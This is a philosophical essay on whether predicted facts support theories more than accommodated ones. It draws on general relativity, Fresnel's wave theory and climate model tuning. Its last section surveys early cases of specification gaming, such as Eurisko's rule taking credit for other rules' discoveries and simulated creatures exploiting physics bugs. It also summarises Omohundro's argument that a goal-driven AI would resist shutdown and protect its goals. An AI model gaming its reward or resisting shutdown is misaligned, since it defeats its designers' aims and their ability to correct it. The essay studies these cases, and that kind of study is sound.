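Suppose that the scatter has a standard deviation of 1 and that measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 give 3, 5 and 7. The line y = 2t + 1 fits exactly, whereas the best curve, y = t² + 1, misses the last measurement by 3. If all versions of each core are equally likely at the start, the data are about 250 times as probable on the straight-line core as on the other. If some straight line is correct, these measurements also raise the probability that it is y = 2t + 1 from one in sixteen to more than a half. The same data can therefore be used to choose the parameters and still strongly support the straight-line core over the other.

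Worrall would say that two of the measurements fix the line and only the third supports the core, so no fact is used twice. Steele and Werndl answer that this wastes information. When measurements contain errors, all three help to determine a and b, and there is no reason to use only a particular two. They seem to be right about how to do the calculation. But Worrall's description explains why the core gains support. Two freely adjustable parameters can fit two points perfectly, and the straight line looks better than its rival because the third point also fits.

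### Facts that everyone already knows

These calculations give E a probability of 0.1, but the theorist who uses E to build a theory already knows it. For her P(E) is 1, and a fact with a probability of 1 cannot raise the probability of anything else. This is the *problem of old evidence*. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that it commits anyone who measures support by probability to the null support thesis. The problem also extends to facts that the theorist knew but did not use. By the same reasoning, Mercury's orbit could not have supported general relativity in 1915 even if Einstein had made no use of it.

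The calculation above uses Howson's remedy, since 0.1 is the probability that someone who knew everything except E would assign to E. On this approach, it doesn't matter when anyone discovered the fact or whether anyone used it to build the theory, and Howson accepts both consequences.

Worrall finds it very hard to make sense of what someone would have believed without knowing E. For Mercury, we have to imagine a physicist in 1915 who knows everything except that the perihelion advances by an extra 43 arcseconds. We must decide whether he knows of Seeliger's hypothesis about matter near the sun, which Seeliger proposed to explain that advance, and whether he knows that the *Entwurf* theory gives Mercury the wrong orbit. If we remove too little of his knowledge, he can infer the missing fact from the rest, but if we remove too much, he no longer resembles anyone who could have judged Einstein's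 theory in 1915. There may be no exact answer, but we can still say roughly how surprising an advance of 43 arcseconds would have been to someone who knew only Newton's theory and the known planets, and that is often enough to tell strong support from weak.

A theorist can also make the opposite mistake and count a known fact twice. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a murder scene, and announces that a rich lady visiting the house is the most likely killer. The detective already suspects the lady partly because of the earring and hair. If these clues justify multiplying the odds of the lady's guilt, relative to another suspect's, by ten, then citing them again as confirmation would multiply the odds by a hundred, as though the detective had found a second, independent set of clues.

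### Climate models tuned to past temperatures

Climate scientists face these questions when they calibrate, or *tune*, a model. Their models include the effect of aerosols, small airborne particles that come partly from industry. Aerosols reflect sunlight and alter clouds, and on balance they cool the planet. Scientists have not been able to calculate the amount of cooling from physics alone, so they often choose the value that makes the model match past temperatures. According to Steele and Werndl, many climate scientists hold that a model's match with the data used to tune it is not evidence for the model. Steele and Werndl quote Randall and Wood, who wrote in 2007 that such agreement "cannot be used to build confidence in that model".

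Steele and Werndl argue that climate scientists do not always follow this rule, and need not. Their first example is a 2002 study in which Harvey and Kaufmann compared two groups of models of the warming of the past two and a half centuries. One group included only human influences, and the other added natural ones, such as changes in the sun. Harvey and Kaufmann varied the cooling by aerosols between 0 and 3 watts per square metre. They also varied the climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, between 1 and 5 degrees. They then looked for the combinations that best matched the temperature record. The best matches all came from the group with natural influences and had aerosol cooling between 0 and 1.5 watts per square metre. The same record therefore narrowed the range for aerosol cooling and favoured one group of models over the other.

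The second example comes from two studies by Knutti and colleagues, which used different models of the ocean. Physical estimates suggested an indirect aerosol cooling of about 1 watt per square metre, with a wide margin of error. After tuning, both groups of models gave nearly the same range for this cooling, so the temperature record did not favour either. If one group had matched the record only with a cooling of between 1 and 2.7 watts per square metre, it would have lost credibility relative to the other, even though both could be tuned to fit, because it would have needed less plausible values.

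In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, Mathias Frisch (2014) defends a version of the climate scientists' rule. He argues for weak predictivism about climate models, the view that a successful prediction can be evidence of merits that are hard to detect in any other way. A good fit can conceal a fault. For example, a model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide can still match past warming if it also exaggerates the cooling by aerosols. The two errors cancel as long as both kinds of pollution grow together, but the model will predict too much warming once aerosol pollution falls. If the model correctly predicts something that nobody tuned it to match, that is some reason to think it is not relying on such a cancellation.

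This is compatible with most of what Steele and Werndl say. Their method works when scientists can list the possible models and say how probable the data are on each, while Frisch is concerned with faults that scientists cannot easily see. Steele and Werndl also grant that some climate scientists have a different worry, that the future climate may depend on processes that past temperatures reveal little about. But if so, past data provide little evidence about a model's forecasts whether or not anyone has used them for tuning, and setting half of the data aside will not help.

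The answer also depends on the statistical method. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, find that ordinary hypothesis tests allow scientists to use the same data for tuning and for confirmation, whereas *cross-validation* partly fits the intuition that they should not. In cross-validation, a scientist leaves out some of the data, fits the model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts what she left out. She repeats this with other parts of the data left out, so that every observation is used for both fitting and testing, but never for both in the same round.

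It is not always clear which data the modellers used. According to RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, most groups do not tune their models precisely to the twentieth-century temperature trend or to a chosen climate sensitivity. But the post discusses a group in Hamburg that adjusted its model to avoid a sensitivity of 7 degrees, and defends the adjustment because plenty of evidence rules out so high a value. The observations behind that judgement constrained the model without determining its output, much as Fresnel's knowledge that fringes exist constrained his theory. The post calls for modellers to be clearer about what they tune, whether explicitly or not.

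### Are prediction and accommodation on a par?

Even if the null support thesis is false, facts used to build a theory may generally support it less than facts it predicted. Peter Lipton gave one reason. A theorist who has to fit an awkward fact may *fudge* by adding an assumption that sits badly with the rest of the theory, as chemists did when they gave phlogiston a negative weight. Other scientists can criticise such an assumption directly, but they may not notice how forced it is, and the theorist may be even less likely to notice. Knowing that she accommodated the fact gives other scientists a reason to suspect fudging that they would not have if she had predicted it.

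Marc Lange changed Maher's coin-tossing example to show how the difference can disappear. In his version, the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. One person announces this sequence in advance, and another sees it and then expects it to continue. We trust the second person's forecast of the next toss almost as much as the first person's, because the pattern suggests that something connects the tosses. In Maher's example the sequence looked random, so only the advance announcement suggested that it was more than a list of unrelated results. Lange concludes that prediction matters in Maher's example because it shows that the parts of a hypothesis belong together, and that it adds little when we can already see that they do.

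Syrjänen concludes more generally, in his 2022 dissertation, that the advantage of prediction mostly disappears or turns out to depend on something more basic once we take prediction's own problems into account. He agrees that overfitting, fudging and searching through data for hypotheses are real dangers of accommodation, but any advantage that prediction keeps is small enough for further accommodated facts to outweigh it. For instance, if a predicted fact multiplied the odds on a theory by ten and an accommodated one by only four, two independent accommodated facts would multiply the odds by sixteen.

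He also questions whether we need a theory's truth to explain its successful prediction. Scientists have proposed many competing theories over a long time, and some were likely to make successful predictions even if they were false. If a false theory has one chance in ten of predicting a result correctly, then among 22 independent false theories the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90 per cent. The success still favours the successful theory over those that failed, and the number of competitors does not change how much more probable the result was if that theory is true than if it is false. But with so many competitors, each should start with a low probability. A theory that starts at 0.04 and passes this test rises only to about 0.29.

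Finnur Dellsén goes beyond parity in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (2025), arguing that accommodation can be better than prediction in one respect. Brush's worry about observers who know what a theory predicts suggests one way this could be true. The astronomers who first measured the advance of Mercury's perihelion could not have biased their results towards a theory that did not yet exist.

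## Can novelty be judged without knowing what the theorist was thinking?

Imagine that a physicist named Clara published the equations of general relativity on the same day as Einstein. She had written down a long list of candidate equations without deriving them from any principle, calculated Mercury's orbit from each, and kept the set that gave the extra 43 arcseconds of precession a century. Suppose also that Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to find the equations. By Worrall's 1978 criterion, the orbit then supports the theory when Einstein proposes it but not when Clara does.

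This is hard to accept, because both papers present the same theory. A colleague who has read both must decide how far to trust the equations when she calculates the bending of starlight, and she will get the same figure whichever paper she takes them from. Leplin objected that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" do not seem to affect a theory's standing in the way use-novelty requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists similar comments by several other philosophers, including Robin Collins and Gardner himself.

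Collins also criticised the argument that makes intentions seem relevant, namely that Clara's equations fit Mercury because she chose them to fit, whereas Einstein's fit because they are true. But the equations are the same, and they imply the advance as axioms imply a theorem. They would imply it even if nobody had ever thought of them, so nobody's intentions can explain why they do. We need to explain instead how a person came to pick a theory with this true consequence.

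Roger White starts from the same point and compares the theorist to an archer. Clara checked her equations against the orbit before she chose them, which is enough to explain why they fit. Einstein did not choose his equations that way, yet they also fit, so perhaps his methods were well aimed at the truth. The fit is therefore evidence about his methods, and this in turn supports the theory. But the colleague still has this evidence when she reads Clara's paper, because Clara's equations are the same ones that Einstein's methods led to.

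Even if intentions do matter, historians may be unable to discover them. Carrier gives the example of Antoine Lavoisier, who explained burning in the 1770s as a combination with part of the air. Historians traditionally held that he started from the fact that metals gain weight when heated in air. Henry Guerlac argued that he started from the gas released when the resulting powder is turned back into metal, and Robert Kohler argued that he was asking what acids consist of. By Zahar's criterion, if Guerlac is right, the release of gas cannot support Lavoisier's theory, though the gain in weight may. If the traditional account is right, the reverse holds. The amount of evidence for the theory would therefore depend on which account historians accept.

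### Asking only what the theorist knew

Gardner counts a fact as novel only if the theorist did not know it when she constructed the theory, because a theorist may use a known fact without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* describes his position as a mixture of strong and weak predictivism. He thinks it matters in itself whether the theorist used the fact, and he treats her ignorance of the fact as conclusive evidence that she did not use it.

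Clara and Einstein both knew about Mercury's orbit, so it is not novel for either of them. But the original problem returns if a mathematician who had never heard of the anomaly reached the same equations. The orbit would then support the theory only for the mathematician. Carrier complains that Gardner's criterion favours the scientist who knows less when two scientists reach the same hypothesis from the same evidence.

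It is also difficult to check what a theorist did not know. Gardner relied on professional ethics. In a passage that Douglas and Magnus quote, he wrote that lying about whether one had predicted a result would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". Carrier replies that the cases differ because other scientists can repeat an experiment, but they usually have to take a theorist's word for what he or she did not know.

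### Used or needed

Worrall's later answer does not depend on the theorist. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, count a fact as novel for a theory if there is a "heuristic path" to the theory that does not presuppose the fact. This is *essential use-novelty*. Clara used Mercury's orbit but did not need to, because Einstein's path to the theory does not presuppose it. The orbit therefore supports the theory whichever of them proposes it.

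Schindler (2013), in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, finds two criteria in both Worrall's early and late writings. On the weaker one, a fact supports a theory if the theorist did not use it. On the stronger one, it supports the theory if the theorist did not need it, which Worrall treats as equivalent to the theory having no free parameter that anyone could have set from the fact. Clara's case meets one criterion but not the other. Schindler thinks that this ambiguity has caused much confusion and that neither criterion works.

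Schindler objects to the weaker criterion too. He argues that historians who study the question for years often cannot tell whether a theorist used a fact, so scientists, who have no special interest in the question, can hardly settle it every time they assess a theory. He also argues that new facts should count for more than old ones even by Worrall's own standard, since we can be surer that the theorist didn't use them. This second argument seems to prove less than Schindler wants, because if we are already sure that the theorist didn't use an old fact, its age doesn't count against it.

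The stronger criterion avoids both difficulties, because anyone can check a theory for free parameters without asking how its author found it. Schindler's main objection to it, which he takes from Eric Barnes, is that the standard model of particle physics has more than twenty parameters that physicists have to measure, and would have rather little support if the measurements that fix them gave it none. But physicists need only about as many independent measurements as there are parameters, and the model must then agree with all the others without further adjustment. Those other results can support it even if Worrall is right about the ones used to fix the parameters.

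The word "needed" causes a different problem. The physicist with the sodium lamp can find the wavelength from either the two-slit fringes or the single-slit band, so she does not need either one in particular. Each result therefore passes the test of essential use-novelty when taken alone, although she must use one of them. To avoid counting both as novel, we have to ask how many of the results she needs as a group. She needs one of the two, so only one counts as novel, which agrees with Worrall's own way of scoring theories.

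Schindler, following Barnes and Hudson, also asks what happens when a fitted theory goes on to make successful predictions. Someone who holds that God put skeleton-like patterns in the rocks can correctly predict that people will dig up more of them. Nobody used the new fossils to build the theory, so by Worrall's rules they should support creationism. Worrall answered in 2005 that a core supports predictions of this kind only if it places logical constraints on them. The wave theory constrains its predictions because it connects the single-slit and two-slit results whatever the wavelength, while creationism implies no connection between the fossils in one quarry and those in the next. Schindler grants that Worrall illustrates the constraints but complains that he never defines them.

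Carrier worries that criteria of this type settle only the easy cases, where the fact was unknown, so the theorist plainly did not need it, or where it fixed a parameter, so she plainly did. In most of the disputed cases, a theory explains a known fact and has no obvious parameter to inspect. Perhaps for such reasons, some philosophers would keep history in the account. Hudson (2007), in *What's Really at Issue with Novel Predictions?*, finds Worrall's defence of a "timeless" predictivism inadequate and argues for a "historicized" one.

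### Leplin's two conditions

Leplin, who had objected strongly to bringing in psychology, gave a stricter account in 1997 of what it means to reach a theory without using a given fact. He stated two conditions that together are enough to make a result novel for a theory.

The *independence condition* concerns the reasoning behind the theory. Leplin reconstructs this reasoning as a valid deduction of the theory's basic hypotheses from assumptions that people already had good reason to accept. He then strips the deduction down until no premise could be weakened or simplified without spoiling it. A result meets the condition if at least one such reconstruction does not cite that result, even in general terms. A lucky guess does not count as a path to the theory, because the guesser has no premises to reconstruct.

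Richard Healey objected in 2001 that perhaps no result could ever meet this condition, because the logically weakest premises may always mention it. A little logic shows how this could happen. Let A be a premise that has nothing to do with Mercury, and let O be the statement that Mercury's perihelion advances by an extra 43 arcseconds a century. We can replace A with two premises:

A or O, and

A or not-O.

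Each of these premises is weaker than A, since each could be true even if A were false. But together they imply A. If O is false, A follows from the upper premise, and if O is true, A follows from the lower one. So the deduction still works, and O now appears in it.

Leplin could reply that the two premises are together equivalent to A, so O contributes nothing, and that A is simpler. But his definition requires premises that are both as weak and as simple as possible, and here those requirements conflict. He would need another rule to distinguish natural premises from contrived ones.

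Leplin's *uniqueness condition* requires that, when the theory first explains and predicts the result, no alternative theory gives a viable reason to expect it. Leplin wants novel success to be evidence of truth. But if two incompatible theories both predict a result, at least one is false and has succeeded by chance, and chance could then explain the other's success too. Husain Sarkar and James Ladyman pointed out that a rival proposed ten years later would weaken the case for truth just as much. Under Leplin's condition, however, the result remains novel for the older theory and cannot be novel for the newer one. The condition therefore makes novelty depend on dates again, now the dates of the theories.

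### Comparing a theory with its rivals

Musgrave had already suggested in 1974 that a fact is novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not predict it. Mercury's orbit is novel for general relativity because it does not follow in any straightforward way from Newton's theory. It makes no difference whether Einstein knew about the orbit, worried about it or used it, so he and Clara are in the same position.

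Worrall objected that Musgrave's criterion makes novelty too easy to obtain. Suppose neither of two rival theories explains a newly discovered fact, and supporters of one quickly add the fact to it as an extra assumption. Their theory now implies the fact and its rival does not, so by this criterion the fact supports their theory. If supporters of the second theory later find a deep explanation of the fact, it still doesn't support their theory, because the first theory already predicts it.

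Mercury is close to being a real example, because Seeliger had already explained the extra advance of its perihelion by positing matter near the sun. The orbit was novel for general relativity if the best rival in 1915 was Newton's theory alone, but not if it was Newton's theory with Seeliger's matter added. In that case, an assumption made to fit the orbit would have stopped the orbit from counting as evidence for Einstein's theory.

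Syrjänen reports a more general objection. If a new theory implies a fact without adjustment, it is hard to see why the fact should fail to support it just because an older theory also implies the fact. The fact does not help us choose between the two, but it can favour both over a third. Barnes adds that the criterion is trivial if it means only that a theory gains an advantage by explaining something its rivals cannot, since everyone agrees that more evidence is better than less.

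Henry Frankel and Richard Nunan proposed variants that take account of how scientists have already used a fact. For Frankel (1979), a fact is novel if it is not similar to one that members of the same research programme have already used to support a theory about the same problems. For Nunan (1984), a fact is novel if nobody has used it to support a theory in a rival programme, or if no such theory can readily explain it. Carrier objects to the word "readily" because rivals with different standards of explanation will disagree about which facts each other's theories can explain. Leibniz, for example, denied that Newton's universal attraction explained anything, and Newton dismissed the hooked atoms with which others had explained why bodies hold together.

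Carrier tries to repair the comparative approach by requiring a theory to explain, besides the fact in question, at least one other independent fact that contradicts the rival theory or lies outside its scope. He defines a fact as a regular connection between two measurable quantities. Evangelista Torricelli's hypothesis that we live at the bottom of a sea of air explained why suction pumps cannot raise water more than about ten metres. It also implied that a heavier liquid would rise less, in proportion to its weight, and that any liquid would rise less on a mountain. Carrier counts these as three facts. Repeating the experiment on another mountain would not add a fourth, because it would only test the same connection again.

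This answers Worrall's objection, since someone who merely adds a fact to a theory explains that fact and nothing else. Carrier also considers Maxwell's theory of gases. Maxwell had pictured atoms as elastic balls, but he replaced the balls with centres of force when the viscosity of a gas turned out to be proportional to its temperature. The change explained this result but no others, so Carrier classes it as ad hoc.

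### Improbable and different in kind

Alai (2013), in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*, starts from the use that scientific realists make of novel predictions. The *no-miracle argument* is that the success of a theory would be a miracle if the theory were not at least approximately true. Mario Alai therefore looks for the kind of success that only truth could explain. He calls a fact *functionally novel* for a theory if

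(1) it is not essential to constructing the theory or choosing its auxiliary assumptions,

(2) it is improbable beforehand, and

(3) it differs in kind from the data that were essential.

It does not matter whether the theorist knew the fact, used it or intended to accommodate it. Conditions (2) and (3) also come in degrees, so one fact can be more novel than another.

These two conditions exclude successes that essential use-novelty allows. Nobody needs the next white swan to conclude that all swans are white, yet its colour is neither surprising nor different in kind from what people have already seen. In the sodium experiment, once the physicist has measured the distance to the first two-slit fringe, she does not need the distance to the second. But the second distance is almost the same kind of fact, and anyone who had seen a few fringes would expect them to be evenly spaced even without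 a theory. The single-slit band meets the conditions better because she makes it with different equipment and its dark lines are much farther apart, and the bright spot in the middle of a round shadow meets them better still.

Condition (3) may be a special case of condition (2). Given the data that went into the theory, but not the theory itself, further facts of the same kind will usually be probable, as with the colour of the next swan. Treating condition (3) as a special case would mean we don't have to measure differences in kind, for which there is no obvious scale. It would still be difficult to say how probable a fact would have been to someone who did not yet know it.

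Alai accepts that two incompatible theories may both imply the same functionally novel fact. In that case, he says, the no-miracle argument gives no reason to prefer either one. This seems better than Leplin's solution, because a theory gets no extra credit for having come first.

### Grounds for endorsement

Barnes thinks the debate should focus on the grounds on which a theorist endorses a theory, not how she arrived at it. To endorse a theory is, roughly, to state publicly that it is probable enough for its later success or failure to affect one's credibility. A fact has *endorsement novelty* for a person if she endorses the theory on evidence that does not include observations of the fact. After using Mercury's orbit to find her equations, Clara might notice that they hold in every coordinate system and conserve energy and momentum. If that alone convinces her to endorse them, the orbit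 has endorsement novelty for her.

Barnes is interested in people who treat other scientists' judgements as evidence. He imagines an evaluator, Eva, who meets either Peter, who predicts a fact N, or Alex, who accommodates it. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Eva gives a theory T a probability of 0.1. T implies N, and if T is false, N has a probability of 0.1. Alex endorses T because it fits his observations of N. He gives Eva no reason to believe T except N itself, so for her the probability of T rises to

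0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53.

Peter endorses T before anyone has observed N. Eva infers that he has some other reason for believing it, and she thinks there is an even chance that this reason is sound. If it is sound, T has a probability of 0.8, and if not, 0.1. His endorsement therefore raises the probability of T to 0.45 before any evidence comes in. When N turns out to be true, it rises to

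0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

The success also raises the probability that Peter's reason is sound from 0.5 to about 0.81, because N had a probability of 0.82 if the reason was sound and 0.19 if it was not. Barnes thinks the special benefit of prediction is that it confirms the background beliefs that led the predictor to the theory.

Endorsement novelty is still relative to a person, since N is novel for Peter but not for Alex. But this no longer implies that one theory has two degrees of support. If Eva meets both men, she combines what she learns from them into a single probability for T. If Peter explains his reason and she can judge it for herself, knowing his biography gives her no further evidence about T.

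Barnes does need to know why a scientist endorsed a theory. Published arguments often show this, but scientists may also be swayed by facts they do not cite. Alai (2016), in *The No Miracle Argument and Strong Predictivism vs. Barnes*, raises a different objection. He thinks that sound background beliefs and a reliable theorist can explain why a prediction gives a theory some support, but not why the most astonishing predictions make us practically certain of it. He argues that explaining this certainty requires the theory itself to be true. The strength of this objection depends on whether any prediction should make us so certain. One reason for doubt is that Sommerfeld's formula for atomic spectra came from a model that physicists abandoned nine years later.

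### When biography still matters

Hitchcock and Sober's example of Penny and Annie, which Syrjänen goes through in detail, helps to show when an evaluator should care about how a theory came about. Penny fits a curve to part of a set of data and uses it to predict the rest accurately. Annie fits a curve to all of it. The danger is overfitting, and Hirotugu Akaike found a way to measure it. To estimate how well a model will predict new data, one calculates

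log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of free parameters. For example, if a model with six parameters scores −40 on fit and one with two parameters scores −42, subtracting k gives −46 and −44. The simpler model should predict better, although it fits the existing data less well.

It does not matter who predicted what if an evaluator can see both curves and calculate their scores, or if Penny and Annie arrived at the same curve, which will predict new data equally well whoever proposed it. If both used Akaike's method, Annie's curve is the better choice because she had more data. Penny's successful prediction is a reason to prefer her curve only when the evaluator cannot examine the curves and either suspects overfitting or does not know whether Penny and Annie guarded against it.

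Lipton's argument about fudging similarly depends on a gap between the support a theory has and the support people judge it to have. Scerri and Worrall answer that suspicions have no place in an objective account of evidence, and that experts can examine the theory to see whether its author fudged it, so they don't need to rely on suspicion.

Scerri and Worrall disagree with Lipton partly about which question philosophers should answer. Scerri and Worrall describe how a theory relates to the evidence, which does not depend on the theorist's biography. Lipton describes what someone who cannot see this relation clearly should believe. Scerri and Worrall are probably right about a theory like Fresnel's, in which an expert can find the one quantity that had to come from measurement. But the theorist's biography can still be informative to an outsider who cannot follow the mathematics, or to experts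 when a theory is stated loosely or has hundreds of adjustable parts. White goes further and holds that even someone with all the evidence available at the time could not be sure how reliable the methods behind a theory are, and that a successful prediction would still be informative.

### Three successes under each criterion

For the sodium fringes, the table assumes that the wavelength is part of the theory and that the physicist obtained it from the spacing of the two-slit fringes.

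| Criterion | Mercury's orbit, for general relativity | White spot, for Fresnel's wave theory | Two-slit spacing, for the wave theory of sodium light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal novelty | No: astronomers had long known it | Yes, unless the forgotten sightings count | No: she measured it before she had the wavelength |
| Heuristic novelty (Zahar) | No: Einstein was trying to explain it | Yes: Fresnel had not considered it | Yes, if she only wanted to explain the single-slit band |
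| Use-novelty (Worrall, 1978) | Probably, unless rejecting the *Entwurf* theory counts as use | Yes | No |
| Theorist's ignorance (Gardner) | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No |
| Essential use-novelty (later Worrall) | Yes: the theory has no parameter to set from it | Yes | No, unless the single-slit band supplies the wavelength instead |
| Independence and uniqueness (Leplin) | Independent, but unique only if Seeliger's hypothesis was not viable | Yes, if Healey's objection can be met | No: the reasoning has to cite the spacing |
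| Absent from the best rival (Musgrave) | Yes against Newton alone, no if Seeliger's matter is included | Yes: particle theorists expected no spot | Yes: particle theorists never derived it |
| Unlike facts the programme has used (Frankel) | Yes: Einstein's earlier theory had failed to explain it | Depends on how much it resembles other diffraction effects | No: wave theorists had long cited such fringes |
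| Unused or not readily explained by rivals (Nunan) | Depends on whether Seeliger's explanation was a ready one | Yes | Yes |
| Functional novelty | Yes, to a high degree | Yes, to a very high degree | No |
| Endorsement novelty | Yes for anyone convinced on other grounds, as Einstein later said he was | Yes: Fresnel endorsed the theory before the test | No: nobody had other grounds for 589 nanometres |

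## Which cases of specification gaming did early AI risk writers already know?

To apply the criteria of novelty to a warning about AI, we have to find out which machines had already gamed their specifications when it appeared, which of those machines its author knew about, and how the argument used them. Fresnel's readers could check where he got the one quantity in his equations that he had to measure, but warnings about AI are mostly arguments in words and have no such quantity.

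Four early cases date from about 1980 to 2002. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, could not have known any of them when he warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. Writers who published from 2008 onwards could have known all four.

### What the designers asked for and what they got

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko around 1980 to discover useful concepts and rules of thumb, including rules for inventing further rules. The program gave each rule a number for its worth, and a rule gained worth by helping to make valuable discoveries. In 1983 Lenat described a new rule that soon rose almost to the highest possible worth. He and his colleagues couldn't see why until they watched it run. Whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found the fault hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules could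 rewrite any part of the program, including a safeguard. He finally made a small part of the code impossible for the rules to change.

In 1994, Karl Sims published his evolved creatures, which were simulated bodies made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to drive the joints. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Sims wanted creatures that walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), evolution first produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body picks up speed as it falls, and some creatures turned somersaults to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle on the ground before he started measuring.

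His swimmers exploited an error in the simulated physics. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances a motion in small time steps and treats speed and force as constant during each one. A part swinging on an ideal spring shows what can go wrong. If h is the length of a time step and ω measures how fast the part swings, each step multiplies its energy by

1 + h²ω².

With steps of a hundredth of a second, the part's energy grows by about 1 per cent in a second when ω = 1, and 2.7-fold when ω = 10. Sims's creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water on this spurious energy. Others threw themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together in a certain way. Sims warned in his 1994 paper that evolving creatures will exploit such bugs, so readers could learn of the problem before the 2018 collection appeared.

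In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. It learned by *reinforcement*, meaning that it tried actions and increasingly chose those that earned more reward. Reaching the goal by chance would have taken far too long, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded the program for riding towards it. At first they did not penalise riding away, and the program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, near the start.

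Circling increased the bicycle's reward because moving away from the goal carried no penalty. On each lap of a circle of radius r, the bicycle gets about 2r closer to a distant goal and then 2r further away. If it gains c for each metre of approach and loses nothing for retreating, it gains about 2rc per lap. If it also loses c for each metre of retreat, it gains nothing. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this remedy. They proved that a designer can add a reward without changing which behaviour is best, provided that the added reward depends only on the change in some score of the learner's situation.

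Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported the evolved radio in 2002. They were using an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors on a circuit board into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One circuit had a suitable output but did not generate the signal itself. It had become a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

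Not everyone would count such a circuit as specification gaming. Adrian Thompson had earlier evolved the connections on a reprogrammable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and its performance fell when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues list the chip among valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, rather than under badly specified objectives. It did, after all, perform the task Thompson set. Bird and Layzell's radio is a clearer case, because it was meant to be an oscillator but depended on a signal from another one.

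### How the stories travelled

These four cases appeared in print, but most such stories did not. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers saw them as bugs to fix, and that papers usually report only the final, successful experiment. The stories therefore circulated in conversation and as comic relief in talks. In 1997, for instance, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by playing extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In the same year, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and the software quickly got almost perfect scores. It applied so much force that the number in the simulator overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as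 a very gentle landing.

A risk writer in 2008 could have heard either story from a colleague without citing it, so writers may have known of more cases than their citations show.

The 2018 collection is useful for checking what happened, because the people who ran the experiments wrote the accounts, and Sims was one of the co-authors. It is much less useful for judging how often machines game their objectives, because the organisers asked mailing lists for anecdotes and did not ask for experiments that went as planned. They received 90 submissions and published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They say that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises them, but this is their impression as practitioners, and they suggest a survey to measure how common surprises are.

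People most often retell the stories that make the point most neatly, and the most popular one may never have happened. In the usual version, the United States Army trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did very well on the researchers' pictures but failed when the Army tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

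### Warnings that needed no machine

An author may cite a machine as a *premise*, so that the conclusion loses support without the example. They may instead cite it to *set the problem* they want to explain or solve, or only to *illustrate* a conclusion they support with other arguments. An author may do more than one of these in the same text.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) relied on a real machine for only part of his case, to refute the idea that machines can produce only what people have put into them. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the full control of their makers. He added that they may act too fast for us to understand what they are doing in time to stop them.

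According to Wiener, the checkers program's one fault was clumsiness at the end of the game, where it kept using a strategy suited to the middle, so it was not a case of specification gaming. He illustrated his warning about purposes with invented cases and fiction. A factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games may win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for victory leave out what the country wants. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

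Wiener's general argument is that when two very different agencies work together, and one has told the other only part of what it wants, the result will be unsatisfactory. If we also can't intervene once the machine has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This argument doesn't depend on the checkers program, and he had already used the monkey's paw to warn about learning machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

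Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program at IBM, published a reply in *Science* later in 1960. He argued that machines have no originality or intentions of their own and only carry out the intentions of their programmers. This counts against Wiener's use of the checkers program, but less against his warning about purposes, because the machine that ruins the bottle factory's owner does exactly what he programmed it to do.

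The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro also argued mainly from general principles. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He gave the argument in a short talk the same year and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He starts with any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. If its preferences are inconsistent, it can waste resources by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such faults. According to an economic theorem, it will then behave as if it maximised the expected value of some *utility function*, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is.

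The particular drives follow from asking what would help such a system. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess will win no more games after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire computing power and energy, which would help it win, and to protect its utility function, because a future version with other goals would win less at chess. None of these steps depends on anything a machine had already done. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares tried to put the argument into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where they describe such arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical".

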